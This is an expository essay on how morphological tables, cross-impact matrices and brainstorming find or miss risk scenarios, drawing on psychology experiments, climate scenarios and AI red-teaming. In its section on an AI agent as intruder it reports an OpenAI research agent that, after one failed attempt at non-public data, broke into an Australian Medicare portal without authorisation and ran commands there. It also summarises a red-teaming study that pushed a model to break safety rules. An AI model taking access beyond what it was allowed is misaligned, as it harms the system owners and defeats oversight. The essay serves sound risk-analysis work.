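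Omissions also occur inside each model. If an attacker has two independent ways into a system, which succeed with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Modellers often add a "leak" term for routes they haven't thought of. With a leak of 0.1, the chance rises to about 0.35. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero for simplicity, so an unlisted route adds nothing to the estimated risk unless the experts allowed for it in their other estimates.

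Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level among the scenarios they assess, rather than a sum. This figure is correct even if the list of scenarios is incomplete, as long as it includes the worst one. However, like a probability cut-off, it does not account for how small risks add up.

SaferAI could estimate the risk it left out by also modelling a few of the 140 grouped combinations, chosen at random. The estimate would be rough, especially if a few combinations cause most of the damage. But finding several large risks in the sample would be strong evidence that the selection rules had left out too much.

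## Do these methods find scenarios that free brainstorming misses?

Experiments provide fairly good evidence that people who list possibilities without a table miss most of what others in the same position think of, and that they rarely notice. There is much less evidence that using a table to cross factors solves this problem, and most of it comes from studies of engineering students designing products.

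### How much people leave out

In the early 1980s, psychologists at the University of Oklahoma studied "act generation", in which someone facing a practical problem lists every action that might solve it. Listing dangers is similar, since both tasks require people to think of possibilities before judging them. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 graduate students in psychology how their department could keep attracting talented graduate students. Conditions were close to ideal, since the students dealt with the subject every day and had unlimited time. Most took about 90 minutes. When they said they had run out of ideas, the experimenter asked them to continue. They then had a week to write down anything else that occurred to them.

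After merging duplicates, the experimenters had 180 different actions. The average student named 26 of them (14 percent), and the most productive named 63 (35 percent). The extra week added only about two ideas per person.

The pooled list was probably incomplete too. Twelve lists of 26 make 312 entries, so the average action appeared on fewer than two lists. Suppose there were $N$ possible actions, each equally likely to occur to any student. The expected number of different actions on the 12 lists would then be

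$$N\left[1-\left(1-\frac{26}{N}\right)^{12}\right]$$

which equals 180 when $N$ is about 240. On this estimate, all 12 students missed about 60 actions. The true number is probably higher, because obvious ideas fill places on many lists while obscure ones appear on none.

The students did much better on broad categories. Nine of the 12 had at least one idea in each of the experimenters' five categories, and ten named the action that later got the highest rating, giving students more money. Their lists differed much more in subcategories, with one student covering 8 and another 26. If people list dangers in the same way, a panel can probably name most of the broad headings for a table but will miss many of the specific cases under them, which crossing factors is meant to supply.

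Engelmann and Gettys cite an earlier experiment in which substantial payments improved neither the number nor the quality of ideas. They also cite studies in which car mechanics and curriculum advisers did nearly as badly as non-experts when asked for possible explanations of a problem. In their own study, graduate students beat undergraduates even on a problem outside their field, and scored about twice as high on a test of thinking up unusual uses for objects. An AI company choosing people for a scenario workshop might therefore look for this ability as well as technical knowledge.

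More time may not help much either. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) summarises an experiment in which people returned to a problem after a week and mostly produced variations on their first ideas. In another, participants who had explained one possible outcome of a situation kept returning to the factors in that explanation when they listed alternatives. A brainstorming group that begins with a vivid story about a stolen model could likewise keep returning to the factors in that story.

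In one of the Oklahoma experiments, groups that discussed a problem did worse than the same number of people working alone, whose lists the experimenters then combined. People who exchanged ideas by computer, without social contact, did slightly better than both. A fair test of a table would therefore compare it with separate lists merged afterwards, which are easy to collect. In the graduate-student study, merging 12 lists gave about seven times as many ideas as the average person produced.

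### Gaps that people fail to notice

An incomplete list would be less of a problem if its readers could tell how much was missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), tested this with a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. The full diagram's seven branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. Other participants saw a diagram with three branches missing, so they should have put all the cases belonging to those branches under "all other problems".

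College students hardly noticed when parts of the diagram were missing. With the full diagram, they put about 8 of the 100 cases under "all other problems". When the starting system, ignition and vandalism were missing, they should have put about 47 there, but they put only 14. Experienced mechanics noticed more, but they added only about half as many cases to that category as they should have.

In *Risk*, a later guide to public controversies about hazards, Fischhoff concludes that people "will not even notice how much has been left out". He adds that their estimates of the main causes of death depend strongly on news coverage and on how many victims they know. People brainstorming about AI would probably also start with incidents they had seen in the news.

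The car experiment casts doubt on one remedy for incomplete risk assessments, Kaplan and Garrick's extra row called "other". If experts fill in that row by intuition, they will probably underestimate it. Most participants gave little weight to what was missing from the orderly diagram in front of them, and a morphological field without a column for, say, theft by employees might also look complete. Participants never saw an unstructured list, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have made the gap easier or harder to notice.

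Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may put those causes under one of the remaining branches, as when someone counts a faulty ignition as an engine problem. Or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. Someone building a risk table could reduce the first problem by collecting separate lists from several people, the second by writing clearer definitions, and the third by telling the panel that the table is an unfinished draft.

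Fischhoff still recommends checklists and diagrams for examining risks. He argues that they help people use all the knowledge they have and admit what they are leaving out, though they don't create knowledge. A table can do this only if the panel uses it to ask what is missing.

### Does a table help people think of more?

Engineers have tested morphological analysis as an aid to invention. In their morphological charts, the factors are the functions a product must perform, and the states are the possible ways of performing each. The designer creates a concept by choosing one way to perform each function.

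The most direct comparison with brainstorming is by Daly and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Ideation Techniques for Beginning Designers*. They taught 102 first-year engineering students one of three techniques and gave them 25 minutes to work alone on a design problem. Some students brainstormed, some used morphological analysis, and the rest used design heuristics, a set of prompts that suggest ways to develop or change a design. Judges then rated the results:

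| Quality | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of ideas | Highest with brainstorming |
| Variety of each student's ideas | No significant difference, after allowing for the number of ideas |
| Creativity | Near the middle of the scale with all three techniques |
| Elaboration | Higher with morphological analysis and heuristics |
| Practicality | Highest with heuristics |

Morphological analysis produced fewer ideas than brainstorming, and they were no more varied. However, students worked out the ideas from morphological analysis in more detail, which would help a risk modeller who needs every step from a hazard to a harm.

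The study doesn't rule out a benefit for variety. If the students were divided about equally, each technique had 34, which is usually enough to detect only differences of at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The 25-minute limit also favoured brainstorming, because students using morphological analysis had to divide the problem into functions before they could combine anything. That limit is reasonable for testing a classroom exercise, but a risk panel might spend days on its table.

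A creativity rating also doesn't measure whether an idea is new to the people who need it. For a list of dangers, the useful measure is how many important scenarios a group lists that no other group does. A group could score well on average creativity while adding nothing to what others had found, or score poorly with 50 dull scenarios and one important one that everyone else had missed.

*Concept Exploration Through Morphological Charts* (Smith, Summers and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments on the shape of the chart. Students designed either a burrito folder or a pet feeder, using charts with many functions and few options per function, few functions and many options, or roughly equal numbers of each. Shape matters because charts with the same number of entries can give different numbers of combinations. Twelve entries give 36 combinations when arranged as two functions with six options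 each, and 81 when arranged as four functions with three options each. *Effect of Functional Ordering on Morphological Chart Exploration* (Chawla, 2018) examines the order in which a chart lists its functions. Both projects are about making a better chart. Every group in the 2012 experiments used a chart, so the results can't show whether designers without one would have done worse.

The Oklahoma group's experiments give the strongest hint that structure increases variety. In one that Gettys describes, people trained to analyse and define a problem covered more of the general types of solution to a shortage and thought of more indirect solutions. In another, some participants received general strategies as hints and others received specific examples. People could turn a general strategy into specific ideas, but they struggled to see the general idea behind an example and use it to produce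 others.

That suggests wording table entries in general terms. The entry "gains access by deceiving a person" could lead a panel to phishing emails, false job applications and fake repair visits, whereas "phishing email" may lead only to more phishing emails. However, the experiments were about solving a shortage, and problem analysis isn't the same as crossing factors, so this is only a plausible extrapolation.

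In all of these studies, people used a table to help them think, and no computer generated or selected the configurations. A student with a chart and 25 minutes may never consider its more unusual combinations, whereas a covering array would give a reader a list of configurations that includes every pair of states. The disappointing results from design classes are therefore weak evidence about whether such a list would help a careful panel.

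### Checking the climate scenarios afterwards

Another test is whether experts' existing scenarios overlooked consistent combinations. In 2000 the UN's climate panel published a widely used set of emissions scenarios. Its four main storylines each paired economic or environmental priorities with a globalising or a regional world. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving Environmental Change Research with Systematic Techniques for Qualitative Scenarios*, re-examined the scenarios with cross-impact balances, a method for finding combinations whose states support one another.

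They found that the four storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and that the set under-represented one type of consistent future, in which development depends heavily on carbon-intensive energy such as coal.

That omission looked important in the following decade. Global carbon dioxide emissions grew by about 3 percent a year in the 2000s, up from about 1 percent in the 1990s, and much of the increase came from coal burned in China. A planner who had taken carbon-intensive growth more seriously in 2000 would have been better prepared for those years. Emissions growth then slowed to about 1 percent a year in the 2010s, so the case for taking such a future seriously depends on the period one looks at.

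This is the most encouraging result for these methods outside the laboratory, but it has a serious weakness. Schweizer and Kriegler published in 2012, when everyone could see what had happened to coal, and even careful analysts may judge an influence to be stronger after watching it operate. A fairer test would have used a matrix completed in 2000 and left unchanged. The diversity measurements by Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues also suggest that the climate panel's set was too narrow, but they were made even later.

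The original set came from crossing two broad choices, not from free brainstorming, so the comparison is between a small table developed through discussion and a larger one with explicit judgments. Carbon-intensive growth was not a new idea, because the 2000 report included a fossil-fuel version of one storyline. The later analysis identified a familiar type of future that deserved more attention, which is useful but easier than finding a danger nobody had described.

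Schweizer and O'Neill (2014) went on to use cross-impact balances to construct combinations for a new generation of climate scenarios, instead of checking an old set. Their work shows that climate researchers can use the method from the start of scenario development. They did not run an experiment comparing people who had a matrix with people who didn't, so we can't tell from their work whether the matrix produced scenarios that discussion would have missed.

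The climate case, like the coverage counts for the British government's scenarios, supports checking existing AI scenario sets for neglected combinations. It gives less reason to trust the particular combinations that a cross-impact matrix favours for AI. Climate researchers can base their judgments on long records of population, income and fuel use, while a panel on advanced AI has to guess at many of the influences.

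### Crossed instructions for testing AI models

The closest evidence from AI concerns red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave badly. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave 225 testers instructions that a program had assembled from up to five factors. The instructions named a safety rule to break, how hard to push, and the kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information. For rules against hate speech and stereotypes, they also named a demographic group defined by race, gender or both. The program chose these values at random, while testers chose their own topic and committed to it. The testers produced 8,360 conversations with one of Google's models in January 2024.

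Random crossing of this kind covers each pair of states many times, even when it covers each full configuration only a few times. If 8,360 conversations were divided evenly over a table of ten yes/no factors, each of the 1,024 configurations would appear about eight times and each pair of states about 2,090 times.

Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with two sets in which testers had more freedom, one from Anthropic and one from an event at the DEF CON hacker conference. They also included real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved in an undesirable way. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each set, grouped them all into 20 topics by similarity and counted how many fell into each. Their counts make it possible to calculate how widely each set of tests ranged:

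| Measure | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations in the three largest topics | 56% | 52% | 43% |
| Effective number of topics | 7.4 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| Overlap with the flagged conversations | 31% | 30% | 45% |

The effective number of topics is $1/\sum p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of conversations in topic $i$. An even spread over all 20 topics would give 20, and a single topic would give 1. The overlap is the sum over all topics of the smaller of the two sets' shares, so identical distributions would give 100 percent.

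By these measures, the crossed instructions did not produce a wider range of topics than open-ended testing, and the STAR conversations were slightly more concentrated than either alternative. Weidinger and colleagues describe their method as improving coverage, but elsewhere they make the more defensible claim that it gives more control over what testers explore without increasing clustering. Gender bias, racism and medical topics were the largest groups because the instructions specified them. The open-ended testers also clustered, but around subjects nobody had set as the main targets, such as malicious requests and personal data.

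The comparison is rough because the projects differed in their models, testers and purposes as well as their instructions. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they used existing datasets instead of running a controlled experiment. The grouping may also reflect differences in writing style. If a team wants to study stereotypes, it isn't a problem that most of its conversations are about them.

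STAR offers better evidence for crossing factors when the question is narrower. The AI model tested was not significantly more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about any single race or gender. However, a statistical model that included combinations of race and gender explained its failures significantly better than one that treated the two separately. The AI model reproduced stereotypes about women of colour more often than about white men. Testing one factor at a time could have missed that pattern, and an open-ended project might not have collected enough conversations about each combination to detect it.

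Crossing therefore helped measure a failure that depended on two factors together. It didn't reveal an unfamiliar type of harm, since researchers had already worried about such combinations and built the table to look for them.

The number of failures also depended on who judged them. Annotators who belonged to the group that a tester had told the model to attack said the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for annotators outside the group. An experiment on scenario lists would face a similar difficulty, since security engineers and doctors might disagree about which new scenarios were worth having.

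There appears to be no controlled study comparing people who list AI harm scenarios using a table or cross-impact matrix with people who brainstorm them, given the same time and expertise. STAR examines attempts to provoke bad answers from a chatbot. These attempts are much shorter and easier to check than scenarios about how an AI system could cause a catastrophe.

### When a table gets in the way

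The flagged conversations in STAR show how the choice of factors can leave out common problems. Thirty percent concerned advice and recommendations, but that topic made up only 1.3 percent of the STAR conversations. Another 13 percent concerned images and software, which no STAR conversations in the sample covered, partly because testers couldn't upload files. Many of these problems may have been annoying rather than dangerous. Open-ended testers did no better on either topic, so these gaps aren't specific to tables, but adding more combinations of the same five factors would not have filled them.

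Filling in a table is also hard for beginners. Leahy, Daly and Seifert (2018), in *Supporting idea generation with design tools*, note that students can use morphological analysis to break up a daunting problem but still struggle to think of options for each part. They found that adding design heuristics as prompts helped. A risk panel could have the same difficulty with a column such as "ways an AI system avoids shutdown", where the quality of the entries depends on the panel members' imagination. If the options under every heading are obvious, crossing them will mostly produce obvious combinations, along with some absurd ones.

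A structured aid may also draw attention away from the whole. Murphy, Daly and colleagues (2017), in *Supporting Novice Engineers in Idea Generation using Design Heuristics*, found that design heuristics tended to produce ideas about specific components and functions, while brainstorming led to more complete systems. For that reason, they suggest teaching several techniques. Morphological charts are a different technique, but they divide a problem into parts even more strictly. Someone who combines the chart entries "thief", "open internet" and "nobody checks" may never ask why the thief wants the model.

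Crossing more factors makes this harder. Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five because testers can keep only so much in mind, and they used at most two demographic characteristics at once. They also warn that specialists may struggle to use their expertise when they are told exactly what to try. They suggest letting specialists treat a combination as a starting point and depart from it. A biologist who receives an implausible combination of actor, tool and target might then change the tool and describe a danger that isn't in the table.

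Filling in a table also takes time that the same people could spend on other methods. Ten experts who devote two days to judging pairs could instead write separate lists, read one another's and write more. Given how much the 12 Oklahoma students gained from pooling, this simpler method might find as many new scenarios as the table. Nobody seems to have run that comparison for AI risks.

Whether experts brainstorm before or after seeing the table may matter more than the choice between the two methods. Experts who see a finished table first may accept its columns as complete, as the students did with the car diagram. If they write their own lists first, the organisers can add any missing factors to the table before combining them, and can later count the scenarios that came only from the table.

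## What can still be missing after the combinations have been listed and cut down?

A finished list can lack a scenario because the panel struck it out or because the table never contained it. A critic can find a wrong exclusion in the matrix and reverse it, but there is no record of a scenario that depends on an unlisted state or factor.

### A government that steals money

On or about 21 February 2025, hackers stole about 1.5 billion dollars in virtual assets from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* places the hackers in a unit of the country's main foreign intelligence service. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* calls the theft the largest cryptocurrency heist in history.

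In the misuse table with 81 configurations, the panel ruled out combining "state" with "money" because governments can raise taxes. The Bybit theft refutes that reason, which was about what governments want and had nothing to do with AI. The theft isn't evidence that a state has used advanced AI to steal.

That one mark removed nine of the 81 configurations, and neither of the other two strikes would have removed any of the nine. In general, striking a pair of states from factors with $n_i$ and $n_j$ states removes this share of the table:

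$$\frac{1}{n_i\,n_j}$$

Adding factors doesn't shrink the share of configurations that one wrong exclusion removes. Ten factors with three states each give 59,049 configurations and 405 pairs of states, and wrongly excluding one pair removes 6,561 configurations, again a ninth. Johansen's group excluded the pair "state" and "economic gain" from the Norwegian defence table, where it occurs in 48 of the 768 configurations.

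A large matrix will probably contain some pairs that were wrongly struck out. If each strike independently has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, a panel that strikes 40 pairs has a 55 percent chance of making at least one error.

Errors are easier to find when the panel writes down its reasons. Anyone who reads "governments can raise taxes" can think of a government cut off from foreign banks, but an X alone gives a critic no reasoning to check. The reason also suggests a fix, because it shows that "State" covers governments with very different finances. Ritchey recommends splitting an entry that is too broad to show such differences. Separating governments that are short of foreign money from those that aren't increases the table from 81 configurations to 108 and lets the panel strike one pairing and keep the other.

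A panel can also review the pairs it has struck out by how much harm they might hide. Suppose it is 95 percent sure that a pair can't occur. If the pair can occur, the resulting scenario has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost 10 billion dollars. The expected damage is then 0.05 × 0.01 × 10 billion, or 5 million dollars a year, which easily justifies an hour of reading. Ritchey lets panels define their own marks, such as "wild card" for something that new technology might make possible, and a panel could add one for "unlikely but disastrous". Johansen's group struck out about 120 pairs, and sketching the worst scenario behind each would take about ten hours at five minutes per pair.

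### An AI agent as the intruder

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into a web portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had set the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence. The agent tried to get non-public data from a national health institute, failed, and turned to the Medicare portal. There it found that it could send commands to the server, without an account or password, through the page where the public requests reports. It read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file.

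OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Australia's deputy prime minister described the impact as relatively minor, because the data were aggregated statistics and the agent had not reached any individual's medical records.

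The misuse table has no place for this event in any of its four columns:

| Column | States in the table | The Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Individual, criminal group, state | An AI agent doing a research task |
| Model access | Hosted with safeguards, open weights, stolen weights | The developer's internal model, without the usual safeguards |
| Target | Private persons, a company, the power grid | A government agency |
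| Aim | Money, disruption, espionage | Information for the research task |

If a panel fixed only the most obvious gap by adding "AI agent" to the actor column, it would get 27 new configurations but still miss a repeat of the breach, because the other three columns also lack the right state. Adding the missing state to every column gives 4⁴ = 256 configurations, and exactly one of the 175 new ones matches the breach.

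The Medicare breach used the techniques of a cyberattack but was caused by a loss of control, so the teams working on those two risks could each leave it to the other. The table could reasonably be limited to people who misuse AI on purpose. Murray and colleagues divide the subject this way, with only human attackers in their cyber domain and loss of control as a separate domain. In seven of the nine models in the companion paper on cyberattacks, the AI of the time raises the estimated risk by helping those attackers. The team working on loss of control would also have to adapt the step that estimates the risk without AI, because loss of control has no such baseline.

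The breach came about six months into the 12-month period in which Murray and colleagues expected novel scenarios to make up little of the risk. It did too little damage to contradict their forecast, but a table of cyber risks now needs to include an AI agent among its actors.

The breach would have fit in a table built around a different question. The columns of the small table used earlier to define a configuration covered who controls the model, what it can reach and who checks its actions. Its combination of "the developer", "the open internet" and "nobody" is close to what happened, since OpenAI's security team recorded the breach only after a retrospective review, almost two months later. A reader of that row might still not have imagined an agent hacking a health portal. But a second table adds little work, because the two tables have 18 and 81 configurations, 99 in all, whereas crossing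 their seven columns would give 1,458.

A "none of the above" entry is a weaker remedy. In the actor column, it would add 27 configurations with an unnamed actor, which might prompt someone to ask who else could do harm. But the experiment with the car diagram suggests that people would put little under it. Checking real incidents against the table should work better. Murray and colleagues consider reports of AI incidents too scarce for statistical analysis, but one incident that fits no cell is enough to show that a state is missing.

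### The column nobody thought of

A morphological box contains only the combinations of its listed states, although Zwicky held that it contains every possible solution to its problem. A panel can therefore examine all 81 configurations of the misuse table and report complete coverage even if the table lacks an important factor. Murray and colleagues make a claim similar to Zwicky's when they say their method is designed to "exhaustively map out all possible risk scenarios", but they also acknowledge in the same paper that the risk space is too vast for anyone to model every scenario.

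The misuse table lacks a factor for how long it takes someone to notice an attack. In the Medicare case, 83 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's first email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email then sat in a public inbox for a day and a half before the agency's security staff saw it. If everyone involved had known within an hour, the case would still have had the same entries in all four columns. Adding a factor for fast or slow detection turns the 81 configurations into 162, so a reader who had pictured only fast detection would have considered half of them.

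A missing factor can also lead a panel to strike combinations that are possible. The panel struck "individual" with "stolen weights" because one person couldn't steal from a well-guarded developer, but the table has no column for how well developers guard their models. The pair can occur where security is poor. "Governments can raise taxes" likewise depends on those taxes bringing in the money the government wants. An analyst can therefore go through the recorded reasons and underline each condition that isn't a column, since some of them should be.

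Disagreement about a single configuration is another clue that a column is missing. If one expert estimates the damage from a criminal group's attack on a company at one million dollars and another at one billion, they may be imagining different delays before anyone notices the attack. Asking what each expert assumed could reveal the missing column, which averaging their estimates would hide.

Splitting a question into finer parts doesn't always help. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who estimates whether an attacker will get into a network draws on implicit knowledge of many possible routes. If the modeller replaces that estimate with specific routes, any that nobody listed are left out. They therefore avoid splitting a step when data exist on its overall outcome but not on how attackers achieve it.

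An analyst can also use such data to check the whole list. If insurers' records showed that a type of attack cost 100 million dollars a year, but the listed scenarios added up to only 60 million, the analyst would know that some scenarios were missing or some estimates were too low. This check works only for harm that already happens often enough for someone to record it.

### The same states in a different order

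A configuration doesn't record which of its conditions came first. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that could help people design dangerous viruses, and companies that make DNA to order begin to screen their customers. The resulting configuration is "open weights, screening in place", whichever happened first. But if the model is published first, attackers can place orders without being screened until the screening starts, whereas if the screening starts first, they face that obstacle from the beginning.

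Listing the orders as well would make the table enormous. For $n$ events that may or may not happen, there are $2^n$ configurations. If no two events happen at the same moment, the number of possible histories is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,k!$$

because any $k$ events can occur in $k!$ orders. Three events give 8 configurations and 16 histories. Ten events give 1,024 configurations and 9,864,101 histories.

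Timing mattered a great deal in the Bybit theft. According to the Wilson Center, employees noticed something was wrong only after the transfer, and CSIS estimates that the thieves laundered at least $160 million within 48 hours. A table with the entry "the company detects the theft" would not distinguish this case from one in which staff stopped the transfer.

Harm can also feed on itself, as when thieves spend stolen money on further thefts. If each success pays for an average of $r$ more successes of the same size, with $r$ below 1, the total damage is

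$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

times the damage from the initial theft. An $r$ of 0.5 doubles it, and an $r$ of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. A model that runs once from attack to damage misses the rest unless experts allow for it in their estimates.

Murray and colleagues use a network without loops and a fixed period of one year. They say that other techniques, such as Markov models, represent changes over time explicitly but need many more states, as well as numbers that people rarely observe. They don't claim that their method suits diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market. These omissions may matter more for AI than for simpler technologies. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) lists hidden feedback as one reason experts' predictions about AI tend to be poor.

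In practice, an analyst can select a few configurations and vary the order of events within each. A scenario with four events has 24 possible orders. The analyst can read through them all in a morning, and many will make no difference. Role-play can also be used to explore sequences, and nobody has to list the possibilities in advance because each player responds to what the others have just done. Avin considers workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools for exploring AI futures, provided they are realistic and draw on data. This judgment comes from surveying the available methods, and a supporting trial would strengthen it.

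### Consistent, likely, familiar and important

When panels judge whether two states can occur together, they can easily strike a pair because it seems unlikely, because they have never seen it, or because they don't think it matters. Murray and colleagues' plausibility rule removes combinations that are "uncommon or unrealistic", which covers rare combinations as well as impossible ones. Their example is that amateurs will typically not attack well-guarded defence targets, which implies that some might.

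Frequency is a poor guide to importance when a few events cause most of the damage. If 99 thefts cost one million dollars each and another costs as much as the Bybit theft, that one accounts for 94 percent of the losses. A filter that favours typical cases would drop it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates probably understate total risk when extreme events dominate, and recommend modelling such events separately.

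A panel can avoid much of this confusion by recording possibility, likelihood, precedent and harm as separate judgments. It would then remove only the configurations it judged impossible, and use the other judgments to decide which of the rest to read first. With thousands left, the panel still can't read them all, but it would know that it had postponed the unread ones without ruling them out.

Separate marks don't help when everyone on the panel is wrong about what is possible. People judge consistency by their own picture of how the world works, so a future that departs from that picture can look contradictory. Avin notes that the history of AI research shows how badly people tend to predict which tasks will be easy or hard for machines. In the misuse table, each state appears in nine of the 54 pairs, so one false belief about, say, what a model with safeguards will refuse to do could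 spoil nine marks, and each would look like a separate finding.

Adding experts cures this only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that each expert's estimate of a probability has a typical error of $\sigma$, and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of $\rho$. The typical error in the average of $m$ experts is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 10 percentage points and the experts' errors are unrelated, averaging ten estimates reduces the error to 3.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten estimates reduces it only to 7.4 points, and averaging a thousand would still leave 7.1. Avin makes the same point about surveys of AI experts, whose estimates "could be flawed in the same way".

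Checking whether estimates agree can't detect a mistake they share. Murray and colleagues had a language model estimate how much AI helps attackers, using scores from two tests of similar hacking skills. The two sets of estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, and the team concluded that the model was internally consistent, but the estimates could also have agreed because the model made the same mistake in both.

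It makes more sense to invite a few people with different backgrounds and ask them specifically to challenge the column headings and the reasons for ruling out combinations. Somebody who investigates sanctions evasion would probably have objected to "governments can raise taxes" at once. Avin warns that too narrow a choice of participants gives a partial view, while too broad a choice can make the exercise unmanageable, so a few well-chosen outsiders may be better than many. Ritchey insists on an impartial facilitator from outside and keeps top managers out of the sessions because they tend to dominate. Both measures should help people speak freely, but they don't supply knowledge that nobody in the room has.

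### How well supported are the safeguards?

| Safeguard | What it can catch | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing down the reason for each strike | Wrong strikes, and factors hidden in the reasons | Ritchey's experience with clients |
| Repeating the calculation with different judgments | Results that depend on a disputed mark or score | Follows from the arithmetic |
| Readmitting very harmful cases | Disasters that the panel struck as implausible | The expected-damage argument |
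| Asking outsiders to attack the table | Missing factors and shared assumptions | One reviewer who caught three falsified estimates |
| Revising the table after judging the pairs | Vague, overlapping or missing states | Ritchey's experience with clients |
| Merging separate brainstormed lists | Anything that at least one person thinks of | Experiments on practical problems |

Merging separate lists has the best experimental support, although the Oklahoma psychologists asked people for solutions, not dangers. Ritchey's advice about reasons and revision is sensible, but he presents it as lessons from projects and reports no comparison of panels that did and didn't follow it. The reviewer in Murray and colleagues' test reviewed numbers with arguments attached. A wrong number is easier to notice than a missing column, so his success is weak evidence that critics would find a missing factor.

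Randomly varying the judgments in Ross and Ross's matrix, however many times, would not have added a sixteenth factor to their 15. A team could be tempted to rely on this safeguard because it is the easiest to automate, but a team with only a day for checking would probably gain more from collecting a few independent lists and looking for items that don't fit the table.

### Estimating what nobody listed

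A team can get a rough estimate of how many scenarios are still missing by having two groups make separate lists and counting the overlap. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in much the same way. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. If the groups list $a$ and $b$ scenarios, with $c$ in common, the estimated total is

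$$N\approx\frac{a\,b}{c}$$

Suppose one group lists 40 scenarios, the other lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 100. Together the groups have found 58 different scenarios, so about 42 are still missing.

The formula assumes that the groups work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find, but some real scenarios are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 100 scenarios, 50 obvious and 50 obscure, and each group finds an obvious one with a probability of 0.7 and an obscure one with a probability of 0.1. On average, each group lists 40 scenarios and 25 appear on both lists, so the formula estimates a total of 64. The groups have found 55 between them and would conclude that about 9 are missing. In fact 45 are missing, about 40 of them obscure.

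Assumptions that the groups share increase the overlap between their lists, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. Choosing groups from different professions should reduce this bias, as should having one group work from a table while the other brainstorms without it. The team also has to decide when two descriptions count as the same scenario, and a loose rule raises the overlap and lowers the estimate. The calculation leaves out scenarios that neither group could have thought of, so it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.
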